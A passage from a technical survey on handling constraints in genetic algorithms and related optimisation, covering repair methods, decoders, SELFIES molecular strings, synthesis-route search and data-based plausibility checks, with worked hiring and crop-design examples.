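Even for surveys, the correction with the fewest changes may not be the most likely one. Kim and colleagues describe a record of a pregnant 40-year-old man. Changing either the sex or the pregnancy removes the contradiction, so counting changes doesn't favor either correction, although they think the pregnancy is more likely to be the mistake at that age. They also show that changing a single value can leave a record at the extreme edge of the real data. The 60-year-old in the hiring example is such a record, with only one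 spare year since the age of six.

Their alternative learns the repair from data. It fits a statistical model of the true values that assigns zero probability to any record that breaks the rules. The model estimates which values are wrong and what they should be at the same time, so it can change two values when the rest of the data make that more likely. Kim and colleagues used it to correct records from the 2007 US Census of Manufactures. Newer models do something comparable for molecules, replacing one that nobody can make with a similar one that a chemist could. A repair learned from real cases is likely to produce ordinary candidates. That suits a census, but in a search for something new it may remove the unusual candidates the user hopes to find.

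Computing time limits the fewest-changes method too. Kunnathur and Liepins (1986) describe the problem as NP-hard for coded answers and general rules, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The implied rules can also be too numerous to list. *Extending the Fellegi-Holt Model of Statistical Data Editing* (2002) reports that some situations involve more than 10³⁰ distinct patterns of rules, so its method finds only an approximately minimal set of changes.

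A later proposal, *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, counts editing operations instead of changed features. In the hiring example, one operation could add ten years to both age and work, so that repair would count the same as changing either alone.

### Keeping the repaired version or only its score

A program that stores the repaired version in the population uses Lamarckian repair. The name comes from the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on changes they acquire during their lives. In Baldwinian repair, the program keeps the original candidate and uses the repaired version only for scoring. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin, after whom it is named, argued that learning can help an animal to survive and breed even though its offspring don't inherit what it learned. Michalewicz, in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques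 in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, expresses this second option as

score(X) = f(Y),

where Y is the repaired version of X.

Under Baldwinian repair, the 30-year-old with 40 years of work stays in the population but scores 6 instead of 36. The candidate no longer benefits from being impossible, and later generations can still use its combination of values. This avoids the loss of variety that occurs when a repaired child replaces the original and is a copy of its parent.

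The drawback is that the population may still be full of impossible candidates. If the repair changes age and work, the 20-year-old with 40 years of work scores 10, the same as the best candidates who could exist. The program must therefore return the repaired version at the end, not the stored one.

Coello Coello reports that Liepins and colleagues never replaced the original candidates with repaired versions, while Nakano always did. Many programs replace only some of them. Orvosh and Davis got their best results on combinatorial problems, such as choosing or ordering items, when they replaced 5 per cent. Michalewicz later found 15 per cent best for numerical problems with non-linear constraints. Both figures come from particular sets of test problems, so a user with a different problem would have to try several rates.

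### GeCo: rules and repair in one system

Schleich and Zhang's system GeCo builds Lamarckian repair into a genetic algorithm for counterfactual explanations. It starts with the record of an applicant a model rejected and favours copies with small changes to few features.

The user supplies a database of real records and can group features that belong together, such as education and income. GeCo then takes the values for a whole group from a single real record, choosing common combinations more often. The user also writes rules. In the main example, gender can't change, age can't decrease, and education can increase only if age increases by more than four years.

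Before the search, GeCo fills in the applicant's values in the rules. For a 22-year-old woman at education level 3, the last rule becomes "if education is above 3, age is above 26". GeCo also removes values that break a rule by themselves, such as ages below 22, so mutation cannot choose them. GeCo then checks only the rules that link different groups during the search.

The first generation contains copies of the applicant with one group of features changed. Each later round of mutation changes one more group. Crossover combines changes from the best candidates that changed different sets of features, so a candidate with a new age and another with a new education and income can produce a child with all three.

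GeCo checks and repairs each new candidate before adding it to the population. For example, if mutation raises the applicant's education to level 4 but leaves her age at 22, GeCo replaces her age with one above 26 from the database. When several rules apply, it goes through them in a fixed order, a procedure that Schleich and Zhang call an action cascade.

GeCo then gives each candidate x′ a score, with lower scores being better:

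- d, if the model accepts the candidate
- d + 1 + (1 − M), if the model rejects it

Here d is the distance from the original applicant, on a scale from 0 to 1, and M is the model's output, which must exceed 0.5 for acceptance. The extra 1 puts every accepted candidate ahead of every rejected one, much as Deb's rules put feasible candidates ahead of infeasible ones. GeCo keeps the best 100 candidates in each generation. It stops when the model accepts the top five and no new candidate has entered that group.

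The fixed order works only if the rules contain no cycle, meaning that no feature depends on itself through a chain of rules. Suppose one rule raises a person's age when it is too low to fit their schooling and work, and another adds a year of work for every year added to their age. If someone whose age only just fits their schooling and work gains three years of schooling, the first rule adds three years to their age. The second then adds three years of work, so the first adds three more years of age, and the repair never finishes.

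GeCo therefore requires acyclic rules. A user can still write any other rule as "if this combination occurs, then 1 = 2". No repair can make 1 equal 2, so GeCo has to discard any candidate with that combination and try again.

Avoiding cycles doesn't guarantee that a repair exists. If two rules require different ages for the same person, a repair that satisfies one breaks the other. In the hiring example, a rule that raises age can't repair anyone with 20 years of schooling and 40 of work, because they would have to be at least 66 and the maximum age is 60.

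The wording of a rule also determines the repair. "If education rises, age must rise by more than four years" is logically equivalent to "if age rises by four years or less, education must not rise", but the first version repairs a candidate by raising the age and the second by removing the extra education. The first is usually more useful here, since the extra education may be why the model accepts the applicant.

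#### Test results

Schleich and Zhang compared GeCo with four other methods on 5,000 cases that a decision tree had rejected, taken from census income and credit-card data.

| Method | How it searches | Found no answer (income data) | Average features changed (credit data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | Genetic algorithm that starts from the rejected case | 0% | 1.27 |
| MACE | Logical solver | 0% | 3.39 |
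| WIT | Looks up the nearest suitable real record | 2.1% | 3.97 |
| CERT | Genetic algorithm that starts from suitable real records | 2.1% | 3.15 |
| SimCF | Changes one random group of features at a time | 1.5% | 2.98 |

GeCo took less than 0.3 seconds per case on average, about a twentieth of MACE's time. WIT and CERT sometimes failed because the database contained no accepted person whose features the applicant could acquire. The last three methods in the table are Schleich and Zhang's own versions or adaptations of other systems, so the originals might have done better or worse.

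On a neural network, the DiCE system was 15.5 times faster than GeCo, but it changed more than five features on average, compared with 1.8 for GeCo.

The other systems in these comparisons couldn't handle if-then rules, so Schleich and Zhang switched those rules off for every system, including GeCo. The tests therefore show that GeCo searches well under simple rules, such as "age can't fall", but not how much its repair cascade contributes.

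In one worked case, the applicant was a 49-year-old woman with a school education who worked 16 hours a week. GeCo proposed a master's degree, which triggered the rule about education and raised her age to 53. DiCE proposed a doctorate at 54, a different occupation, a 40-hour week and a change of sex, among other changes. GeCo's answer is clearly better but still optimistic, because the rule in this test required at least four extra years for any rise in education, however large, and going from school to a master's degree normally takes longer.

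The if-then rules slowed GeCo down because it had to check them for each candidate. The simple rules saved more time than this by removing values in advance. With all the rules on, GeCo ran 18.7 per cent faster on the income data and 9.8 per cent faster on the credit data than with no rules.

### When repair is worth the cost

Repair works best when the program can turn an infeasible candidate into a feasible one with little computation. This is often true of combinatorial problems, where removing an item or swapping two may be enough. Coello Coello cites experiments by Liepins and colleagues in which repair was faster and gave better results than other approaches on a varied set of combinatorial problems. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011) note that Salcedo-Sanz's survey of repair methods finds repair more common in combinatorial than in numerical optimisation. This is consistent with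 repair being easier in combinatorial problems, but doesn't show that it works better there.

The drawback is that someone has to design a new repair for each problem. Coello Coello describes the operators that Xiao and colleagues designed for a robot that had to move between obstacles, which used knowledge of the task to turn a path with collisions into one without. Aickelin tried repairs that exploited the structure of the nurse rosters and shopping-mall layouts. They looked promising, but a different approach depended less on that structure and gave better solutions. In that approach, the genetic algorithm evolves instructions that a separate procedure uses to build each solution.

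The timing of a repair also matters. If the algorithm repairs candidates during the search, it selects among them using their scores after repair, so later generations can improve on them. Repairing candidates after the search can ruin the result, as happened when a solver corrected the loan applications and the model no longer accepted them.

Coello Coello also warns that a repair can introduce a strong bias and harm the search. In the hiring example, a repair that always changes age and schooling can never turn the 20-year-old into one of the best possible people. Randomly choosing which features to change would reduce this bias, but some repairs would then produce worse candidates.

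A mistaken rule does more damage when the program repairs candidates than when it penalises them. The 30-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 10 of work could be a real person who held a job while studying. A mild penalty leaves that person in the population, where the employer might notice that the rule is wrong. Lamarckian repair raises the age to 40, which lowers the score from 20 to 10. The employer then sees only an ordinary 40-year-old, unless the program keeps a record of the original.

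## Encodings and operators that produce only possible candidates

Penalties and repairs deal with impossible candidates after crossover or mutation has produced them. A search needs neither if its encoding cannot represent an impossible candidate, or if its operators always turn possible candidates into other possible ones. GeCo keeps small groups of features possible by copying their values together from one real record, as it does with education and income, while other programs keep the whole candidate possible.

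### Decoders

A decoder is a procedure that converts stored values into a candidate. If it can return only feasible candidates, crossover and mutation may change the stored values in any way they like. For the small hiring example, the program could store three numbers between 0 and 1 and read them in order:

A = 20 + 40u₁

E = 10 + u₂ · (min(20, A − 6) − 10)

W = u₃ · min(40, A − 6 − E)

The first number sets the person's age. The second sets how much schooling they have finished, within what is possible at that age, and the third sets how much of the remaining time they have worked. If the features can take any value in their ranges, every set of three numbers describes a person who obeys the rule, and every such person can be represented by three numbers.

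In this encoding, the 60-year-old parent from the earlier crossover, with 13 years of schooling and 40 of work, becomes (1, 0.3, 1). The 30-year-old parent, with 20 years of schooling and no work, becomes (0.25, 1, 0). Cutting after the first number gives the child (0.25, 0.3, 1), a 30-year-old with 13 years of schooling and 11 of work, who scores 7. The same cut on the original features produced a 30-year-old with 40 years of work.

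A decoder can also make the search easier. Suppose a search starts from the 60-year-old, changes one feature at a time and keeps only changes that satisfy the rule and improve the score. It can raise the score from 6 to at most 8. With the decoder, changing the 0.3 to 1 raises schooling to 20 and cuts work to 34 in the same step. The new score is 14, the highest that any possible person can have.

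The drawback is that a stored number no longer has a fixed meaning. The final 1 meant 40 years of work in the parent and 11 in the child, so a child can differ from its parents more than their codes differ. The decoder also affects which candidates the search tries first. If it picks each of the five ages equally often, a fifth of the starting population will be 20 years old, although only two of the 50 possible people in the small example are that age.

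### Operators that keep the rules

The solution to many problems is an order, such as the order in which a van visits six customers. Joining the first half of ABCDEF to the second half of CFAEBD gives ABCEBD, in which the van visits B twice and never reaches F. Of the 46,656 six-letter strings that can be made from these letters, only 720 include every customer once.

Order crossover avoids this by keeping a section of one parent and filling the gaps with the missing customers in the order they appear in the other parent. If the child keeps CD from the first parent, and the second parent has the remaining customers in the order F, A, E, B, the result is FACDEB. Mutation can swap two customers, and neither operator can lose or repeat a customer.

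An order can also be the input to a decoder. In the earlier knapsack example, the decoder could go through the items in the stored order and pack each one that still fits. The order stove, tent, blanket gives the stove and blanket, worth 32 points, while tent, stove, blanket gives the tent and blanket, worth 42. No order can produce a packing that exceeds the weight limit. But the six possible orders produce only two different packings, so many changes to the order have no effect.

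For numerical features, Michalewicz describes a method that he and Janikow developed for linear constraints. Before changing a feature, the program calculates the range of values that the other features allow. For a 50-year-old with 13 years of schooling, it would draw the new number of years of work from the range 0 to 31. Crossover takes a weighted average of the parents, which also satisfies the constraints because linear constraints define a convex region. The method needs a feasible starting point but no penalty weight, and Michalewicz reports surprisingly good results on many test functions. The method does not generally work for non-convex regions.

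Producing only possible candidates also prevents a search from passing through impossible ones to reach better solutions, as some penalty methods do. A later method by Michalewicz and Attia kept every candidate within the linear constraints and penalised only violations of the non-linear ones. On one test problem, it did worse than methods that searched the whole space and penalised every violation.

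### Trying again until a child is feasible

The simplest way to keep the population feasible is to repeat crossover or mutation until the child obeys the rules, which requires only a yes-or-no test. If a share p of children is feasible, the program needs 1/p attempts on average. In the hiring example, 84 per cent of the first generation's children were feasible, so each feasible child would take about 1.2 attempts. For the Linux model, fewer than four in 10,000 random settings were feasible, so finding each random starting candidate would take more than 2,500 attempts.

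*A Nested Genetic Algorithm for Explaining Classification Data Sets with Decision Rules* (Matt, Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) studies a problem where random attempts almost always fail. The goal is a short list of if-then rules, such as "if the petal is no longer than 2.45 cm, the flower is *Iris setosa*", that classifies the cases in a dataset. The program chooses rules from a large pool, and the chosen rules must stay within limits on their total number of conditions and total number of errors. The score is the share of cases that the rules cover, minus a penalty for rules that contradict each other.

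For data on finished games of noughts and crosses, the pool held 5,575 rules, and the limits were 150 conditions and 70 errors. A random string of 0s and 1s selects about half the pool, or nearly 2,800 rules. Each rule has at least one condition, so the string far exceeds the limit on conditions.

Matt and colleagues compared several methods on ten datasets. One was a greedy procedure that goes through the rules in a random order, favouring good ones, and adds each rule that improves the score without exceeding a budget. Another was a genetic algorithm that discarded any child over budget. These were the average scores on the noughts-and-crosses data:

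| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm that discards infeasible children | 39.5% |
| Greedy procedure | 78.4% |
| The same genetic algorithm, starting from the greedy results | 78.4% |
| Nested genetic algorithm | 82.3% |

On all ten datasets, the genetic algorithm that started from the greedy results finished with the same average score as the greedy procedure. Its children were rarely feasible, and the feasible ones were no better than their parents, so the population never changed.

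The nested version first runs two smaller genetic algorithms, one to find varied starting candidates within the budgets and one to find mutations that leave both totals roughly unchanged, for example by removing one rule and adding another of the same length. The main search then applies these mutations to each child for as long as they raise its score. The nested version beat the greedy procedure by 1.2 to 8.8 percentage points but took longer on every dataset. Some of the gain may come from the repeated improvement of each child and not from the feasible mutations. The repeated improvement also quickly turned the whole population into copies of one candidate.

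Feasible starting candidates and mutations are easy to find in this problem as stated, because an empty list of rules satisfies both budgets and removing a rule from a feasible list keeps it within them. Matt and colleagues describe both tasks as NP-hard, which is too strong here. The difficulty is finding varied lists that use most of the budget. Finding even one feasible candidate is NP-hard when the features are yes-or-no and the constraints may be any logical rules, because this is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

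Plain rejection works poorly when feasible candidates are rare, even if the starting population is feasible. Michalewicz tested it on five numerical problems where feasible candidates made up at most 0.5 per cent of the search space. It did worse than the other methods, despite the advantage of starting with feasible candidates.

### SELFIES, a language in which every string is a molecule

Chemists usually store molecules in a notation called SMILES, which uses letters for atoms, brackets for branches and matching digits for rings. A random change can easily leave a bracket open or give an atom too many bonds. Krenn, Häse and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)*, introduced a notation with a decoder that prevents both. It reads one symbol at a time, keeps track of how many bonds the previous atom has left, and reduces any bond that asks for more. Krenn and colleagues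 give an example with four symbols:

| The symbol asks for | Bonds left on the previous atom | The decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | – | Fluorine |
| Carbon, double bond | 1 | Carbon, single bond |
| Carbon, double bond | 3 | Carbon, double bond |
| Nitrogen, triple bond | 2 | Nitrogen, double bond |

The result is 2-fluoroethenimine, a molecule in which every atom has an allowed number of bonds. Branches and rings avoid unmatched brackets and digits because the symbol after each branch or ring symbol gives its length. The decoder adds a ring only if the atom at the other end can form another bond.

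Krenn and colleagues tested both notations by making random changes to the string for MDMA, a small molecule. After one change, only 9.9 per cent of the SMILES strings were still valid, and after three changes 1.1 per cent were. All the SELFIES strings were valid. This is a large advantage for a genetic algorithm, because it mutates strings at random and does not learn the grammar of SMILES.

### Whether forcing validity harms language models

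Language models do learn the grammar, so they have less to gain from SELFIES. Michael Skinnider argued in a 2024 paper that invalid SMILES strings help them. According to Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link* (2024), Skinnider found that enforcing valid outputs hampers learning and limits which molecules a model explores. *ChemFixer* (2025) summarises the same work as showing that SELFIES biases what a model learns and makes it generalise less well.

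One plausible reason is that a program can recognize an invalid string as a mistake and discard it immediately, whereas the SELFIES decoder turns a similar mistake into a valid molecule. In the example above, the decoder replaced a requested triple bond with a double bond, and the finished molecule contains no record of the change.

Krenn and colleagues had found an advantage for SELFIES in a different kind of neural network. Out of 10,000 attempts, the best SELFIES version produced 7,889 different valid molecules and the best SMILES version produced 1,855. This doesn't contradict Skinnider, because these counts measure variety, while Skinnider's objection concerns how well the molecules reflect real chemistry and extend beyond the training examples.

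Later results partly support Skinnider. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, asked GPT-4 to write molecules that matched a description. With SELFIES, every answer was valid, but only 17.9 per cent were exactly right. With SMILES, 89.9 per cent were valid and 28 per cent were exactly right, so SMILES did better even with its invalid answers counted as failures. The notation may not be the only cause of the difference, because GPT-4 had probably seen far more SMILES during training.

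*BioMatrix* (2026) compares SELFIES and SMILES versions of one model and finds that each suits different tasks. When the model generated molecules freely, at least 99.5 per cent of the SELFIES outputs were valid, against 95.1 to 99.4 per cent for SMILES. When the task was to include particular chemical groups, the SMILES version succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and the SELFIES version 0.5 per cent. The SMILES version was also better at predicting the products of reactions.

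Tao and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the language model generates SMILES and a program converts only the invalid strings to SELFIES and back, using the SELFIES decoder as a repair operator. This makes every output valid, and the other measures stay about as good as before or improve.

### SynGA: evolving the recipe instead of the molecule

Gao and Coley's results showed that a valid molecule may still be impossible to make. SynGA, a genetic algorithm by Lo and colleagues, therefore evolves synthesis routes.

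Each candidate is a tree. Its leaves are ingredients from the catalogue of 196,907, and each branching point applies one of the 91 reaction templates to one or two molecules. A template specifies which groups of atoms the reacting molecules must contain and how the reaction changes them. The program scores only the finished product, which is the molecule at the root.

Crossover looks at every part of both parents' trees that is a complete route in itself. It randomly picks one part from each parent such that the two products can react with each other, and joins them with a suitable reaction. The child therefore combines something like a fragment of each parent's molecule. Mutation makes one of five changes:

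- **Grow** adds a reaction at the end of the route, with another ingredient if the reaction needs one.
- **Shrink** removes the last reaction and keeps one of the molecules that went into it.
- **Rerun** keeps the ingredients and reactions but chooses different products where a reaction can give more than one.
- **Change internal** replaces one reaction with another that accepts the same molecules.
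- **Change leaf** replaces one ingredient with another that fits the same reaction.

After either of the last two changes, the program reruns the route to find its new product. It chooses Grow and Shrink an eighth of the time each and the other three operators a quarter of the time each. Routes can have at most five reactions. The program either rules out in advance operations that would fail, for example because the product would be too heavy, or retries up to ten times after a failure. Retrying works better here than for Matt and colleagues because the operators already choose compatible reactions and ingredients.

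#### What the restriction costs

Lo and colleagues tested SynGA on 22 standard tasks, such as designing a molecule that resembles a known drug. Each method could score up to 10,000 molecules per task. It then received a result between 0 and 1 for the task, based on how good its ten best molecules were and how early it found them.

| Method | How it searches | Limited to known reactions? | Total out of 22 |
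|---|---|---|---|
| SynGBO | SynGA with learned models | Yes | 16.43 |
| GPBO | Genetic algorithm with a learned model | No | 16.30 |
| f-RAG | Genetic algorithm with a learned model | No | 16.30 |
| Genetic GFN | Genetic algorithm with a learned model | No | 16.08 |
| MolGA | Genetic algorithm | No | 15.69 |
| REINVENT | Neural network that writes strings | No | 15.00 |
| SynGA | Genetic algorithm | Yes | 13.37 |
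| SynNet | Genetic algorithm with learned projection | Yes | 12.61 |

SynGA's total was about 15 per cent lower than that of MolGA, the unrestricted genetic algorithm. The gap varied widely between tasks. SynGA scored slightly higher at designing molecules predicted to act on a dopamine receptor, with 0.976 against MolGA's 0.950. It scored only 0.649 against MolGA's 0.928 at finding molecules similar to albuterol, an asthma drug.

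SynGBO shows that the restriction explains only part of this gap. It fits a surrogate model to the molecules scored so far and uses SynGA to search for molecules that the model predicts will score well. In each round, it proposes up to 1,000 molecules and measures the real scores of the best ten. Another model scores the ingredients so SynGBO can draw mainly from the 1,000 most promising.

SynGBO uses the same ingredients and reactions as SynGA but scored 0.947 on the albuterol task, so good molecules could be made from them, and SynGA failed to find them within its budget. But on a task based on the diabetes drug sitagliptin, SynGBO scored only 0.454, against 0.677 for MolGA.

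GPBO is the fairest comparison for SynGBO because it similarly combines MolGA with a surrogate model. Their total scores are too close to separate, so with a surrogate model, the restriction barely lowered the total score. Adding the surrogate model lengthened a run from about 20 minutes with SynGA to about six hours with SynGBO. The benchmark scores don't reflect whether a molecule can be synthesized, so some of the unrestricted methods' points may come from molecules that nobody can make.

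In docking tests on 15 proteins, Lo and colleagues compared SynGA only with other methods that take synthesis into account. On average, it beat all but one of them while using a quarter as many evaluations, and SynGBO performed best. These tests show that SynGA searches efficiently among molecules that can be made, but they can't show how much docking performance is lost by restricting the search to those molecules.

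### Projecting molecules onto makeable ones

Other genetic algorithms let crossover and mutation produce any molecule and then use a trained neural network to find a similar one with a synthesis route. This learned repair, which Lo and colleagues call projection, depends on how well the network handles unfamiliar molecules, and it can fail. On 1,000 molecules from ChEMBL, SynNet returned a valid route for 85 per cent and the newer SynFormer for 99.8 per cent. SynGA can also project molecules if its fitness score measures similarity to the given molecule, and its routes are always valid.

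With a model to select relevant ingredients, SynGA found closer matches than SynFormer on the ChEMBL molecules, with an average similarity of 0.711 against 0.668. It took about three times as long, but it still led when Lo and colleagues cut its budget to roughly match SynFormer's time. SynGA had an advantage because its fitness score was based on the same similarity measure. SynFormer was slightly ahead on a measure that SynGA did not optimise.

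SynFormer did better on molecules closer to its training molecules. In a set from the company that supplies the ingredients, it found a route to the exact molecule 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 70.7 per cent for SynGA.

Projection can also lower the scores a search has achieved. Lo and colleagues took high-scoring molecules from Gao and Coley's study for which the planning program had found no route, and replaced each with a similar makeable one. On three tasks scored from 0 to 1, the replacements scored between 0.16 and 0.36 points lower on average, whether SynGA or SynFormer chose them. A search that considers only makeable molecules from the start avoids this loss because it doesn't need to replace them afterward.

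### What a guarantee leaves out

An encoding or operator guarantees only that candidates obey the rules built into it. SELFIES enforces limits on bonds, but its molecules may still be unstable or impossible to make. SynGA adds a synthesis route for each molecule, but the route may fail in practice. Lo and colleagues note that their templates do not account for reaction conditions, yield, cost or the arrangement of atoms in space.

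An encoding may also leave out candidates that could exist. Krenn and colleagues converted 72 million known molecules to SELFIES and back, which suggests wide coverage. But *Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types* (2025) points out that SELFIES cannot fully capture the difference between cisplatin, a cancer drug, and transplatin, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement. SynGA cannot propose a molecule that needs a reaction missing from its 91 templates. Adding templates would help, though Lo and colleagues warn that careless additions could make the search slower and less reliable.

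Such omissions are hard to notice. The hiring decoder has no code for the 30-year-old who held a job while studying, so the employer would never see that person.

Guaranteeing that every candidate is possible does not make the score a better measure of what the user wants. In the docking tests, Lo and colleagues included drug-likeness in the fitness score to stop the search from exploiting the docking score. When they chose molecules to illustrate their results, they also required every ring system to appear at least five times in ChEMBL.

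The hiring decoder has the same limitation. All of its highest-scoring candidates have 20 years of schooling and no spare years. One is a 60-year-old who has spent every year since the age of six either at school or at work, which is possible but implausible.

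## Judging plausibility from data when no rules can be written

Penalties, repairs and decoders all need someone to state the rule, such as the one about age, schooling and work, and often nobody can. An apple breeder may know that some combinations of leaf size, branch angle and shoot length hardly ever occur in an orchard, but have no equation for them. If the breeder has measurements of real trees, a program can use them to judge how closely a candidate resembles those trees. This tests plausibility, so it catches impossible candidates only if they also look unlike the recorded trees.

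### Ordinary values in impossible combinations

The easiest check requires each feature to lie between its smallest and largest recorded values. Suppose nobody has written down the rule in the small hiring example, but the employer's files contain each of the 50 possible people once. Their ages run from 20 to 60, their schooling from 10 to 20 years and their work from 0 to 40 years. All 100 combinations lie within those ranges, so the check rejects none of them, and the 20-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 40 of work still wins with 60 points.

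Crop scientists face the same problem when they use computer models to design an ideotype, an ideal combination of plant traits. *Tailoring parameter distributions to specific germplasm* advises keeping changes to a trait within its actual genetic variability. Picheny, Casadebaig and colleagues (2016), in *Using numerical plant models and phenotypic correlation space to design achievable ideotypes*, explain that such limits are not enough because they still allow a plant with every trait at its upper or lower limit, which is highly improbable. With eight traits there are 256 such combinations, and if the score always rises or always falls with each trait, one of them has the highest score.

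A stricter check would accept a candidate only if every pair of its values occurs together in some real record. It would reject the 20-year-old, because nobody of that age has worked for 40 years. It would also reject 43 of the other 49 impossible combinations.

But it would accept a 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling and 20 of work. Each pair of these values appears in the files, but nobody has all three, because that person would have to be at least 42. The six impossible combinations that pass the check score 12 or 20 points, while the highest-scoring possible person scores 10, so the search still returns an impossible combination.

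### Distance to the nearest real record

A program can also measure how far the whole candidate is from the nearest real record. It must first put the features on a common scale, for example by dividing each difference by the feature's range. On that scale, the 20-year-old with 40 years of work is 0.90 from the nearest record, so a limit of 0.5 would reject it.

Candidates that barely break the rule are harder to catch. A 30-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 10 years of work is 0.25 from the nearest record. With the limit at 0.25, this candidate ties for first place at 20 points with four others who are also six years too young.

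A tighter limit would exclude them, but it would also exclude possible people who happen to be missing from the files. Suppose the files had no 60-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 30 of work, one of the four best possible people. That person would also be 0.25 from the nearest record, so distance alone could not distinguish them from the impossible 30-year-old.

The result also depends on how the features are scaled. Here three years of schooling count for more than ten years of age, although nothing in the hiring problem justifies that. Averaging the distance to several neighbours makes the measure less sensitive to a single odd or mistaken record, but it does not determine how to weight the features.

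### Density, and crops that a breeder could obtain

A density model estimates how common candidates of a given kind are, and it can take account of features that rise and fall together. Picheny and colleagues used the multivariate Gaussian distribution, which extends the bell curve to several features. The logarithm of its density is

F(x) = constant − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average record. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Picheny and colleagues call F "feasibility", but it involves no stated constraint, so it measures what earlier sections called plausibility.

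The square root of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a candidate is from the average after allowing for the correlations. Fitting the model to the 50 possible people gives these distances:

| Age, schooling, work | Distance from average | Score | Can the person exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 16, 20) | 1.6 | 12 | No, two years too young |
| (40, 20, 10) | 1.9 | 10 | Yes |
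| (60, 10, 0) | 2.6 | −40 | Yes |
| (30, 20, 10) | 2.6 | 20 | No, six years too young |
| (20, 20, 40) | 5.5 | 60 | No, 46 years too young |

The model easily detects the 20-year-old. But it rates the impossible 40-year-old in the first row as more typical than any of the four best possible people, so any limit that excludes that candidate also excludes those four. This happens because a Gaussian density decreases gradually away from the average, while the hiring rule has a sharp boundary.

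Picheny and colleagues made performance and plausibility two separate objectives, instead of setting a limit, and looked for the Pareto front. They tried this on two simulation models. One predicts the yield of a sunflower crop from eight traits, which they had measured in 89 commercial hybrids. The other simulates the growth of an apple tree from four traits and calculates how much light its leaves intercept. Its data came from 123 offspring of a cross between two apple varieties.

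For the sunflower, they combined the results of the genetic algorithm NSGA-II with those of another population-based search. Each apple simulation took 135 minutes, so they ran only 100 and used a surrogate model to choose half of them.

Staying plausible meant giving up much less performance in sunflowers than in apple trees. The most plausible sunflower was predicted to yield 2.49 tonnes per hectare and the highest-yielding one 2.72, a gain of only 9 per cent. Along the apple front, light interception doubled from 60 to 120. A sunflower breeder therefore loses little yield by choosing a fairly ordinary plant, while an apple breeder has to decide how unusual a tree to aim for.

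The sunflower designs mostly gained yield by changing traits in line with their existing correlations. The main exception was that plants that flower early usually mature early too, and the highest-yielding designs broke that link. The best apple trees combined very large leaves with other traits that do not normally accompany them, and had the longest gaps between leaves that the search allowed. Picheny and colleagues warn that such shoots probably could not support the fruit. The score measured only light, so it did not penalize this weakness. The plausibility measure did rate these trees low, although it contained no information about breaking branches.

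This result is encouraging for a measure that needs no expert rules, but it comes entirely from simulation. *Mechanistic modeling for agroecological adaptation* describes a similar search with a genetic algorithm and stresses that the product is a modelled optimum, not a new cultivar.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a breeder could break it. Two traits may go together because one gene affects both, because their genes lie close together, or because the plant's physiology involves a trade-off between them. In commercial hybrids, they may also go together only because earlier breeders preferred that combination. A density model treats all these cases alike. *A causal inference and Bayesian optimisation framework for modelling multi-trait relationships* infers which traits influence which others in oilseed rape, and finds that these relationships affect the ideal design.

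### Generative models and rules learned from records

A generative model learns from existing records to produce similar new ones. A search can then consider only what the model produces, or use the model to estimate how likely each candidate is. These models can represent much more complicated patterns than a Gaussian, but they often miss exact relationships.

The evidence comes partly from research on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misjudges it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data. Thirteen of the studies used implicit methods, mostly generative models, to keep the relationships between features intact. The review cites a finding by Stoian and colleagues that, in the worst case, 99 per cent of generated samples broke the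 constraints. Output that looks realistic can therefore be almost entirely invalid.

The loan example suggests why. A generated record with an instalment of 330 where the formula gives 332 is very close to a real one by any measure of distance or density, but no such loan exists. A model that learns from examples is unlikely to reject a record for an error of two.

Repairing the generated records afterwards also requires written rules. An alternative is to learn the rules from the data. Dyrmishi and colleagues found five studies that extracted relationships automatically, using methods such as linear regression, correlation analysis and rule mining.

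This would work well in the hiring example if the program compared age with the sum of schooling and work. In all 50 records, age exceeds that sum by at least seven years. The resulting rule is one year stricter than the true one, but it classifies all 100 combinations correctly. However, the program has to test that particular sum, and with hundreds of features there are far too many sums to try. Some patterns that hold in every record will also be coincidences. An expert who could not have written the rule unaided may still recognise it in a list of suggestions and discard the coincidences.

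### Searching when only past data are available

Judging plausibility matters most when the score also comes from past data. In offline model-based optimisation, the program must propose better designs using only a fixed set of existing designs and their measured results. Researchers use it when each measurement requires an expensive experiment, such as making and testing a protein. The usual method is to fit a surrogate model to the data and then search for the design with the highest predicted score.

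Searching a surrogate model tends to lead away from the data, towards designs that the model overrates. An offline search takes no new measurements that could correct the model. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors accumulate as each step takes the search further from the data. In the paper's four-variable test problem, the surrogate estimated which direction leads uphill much less accurately when it was trained on only a small part of the data.

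In *ROOT*, Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025) group the usual responses into three kinds. Some methods lower high predictions for unfamiliar designs, some use inverse models to work backwards from a desired score to a design that might achieve it, and others learn a procedure for moving from poor designs to good ones. Inverse models also have to extrapolate when the desired score is higher than any in the data.

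#### Conservative objective models

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) proposes a surrogate that avoids overestimating unfamiliar designs in the vicinity of the data. During training, gradient ascent looks for designs that the current surrogate rates highly, and the training then pushes their scores down. If h is the surrogate, x a design and y its measured result, the training minimises

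L(h) = ½ · mean over the data of (h(x) − y)² + α · (mean of h over the designs found − mean of h over the data)

The first term rewards accuracy on the recorded designs. The second grows when the surrogate rates the newly found designs above the recorded ones, and α sets its weight.

The two hiring models from earlier give the 20-year-old with 40 years of work 60 and −32 points, but they agree on every possible person, so they have the same loss in ordinary training. If gradient ascent finds this 20-year-old, the second term makes the first model's loss higher by 92α, so conservative training favors the model that gives −32.

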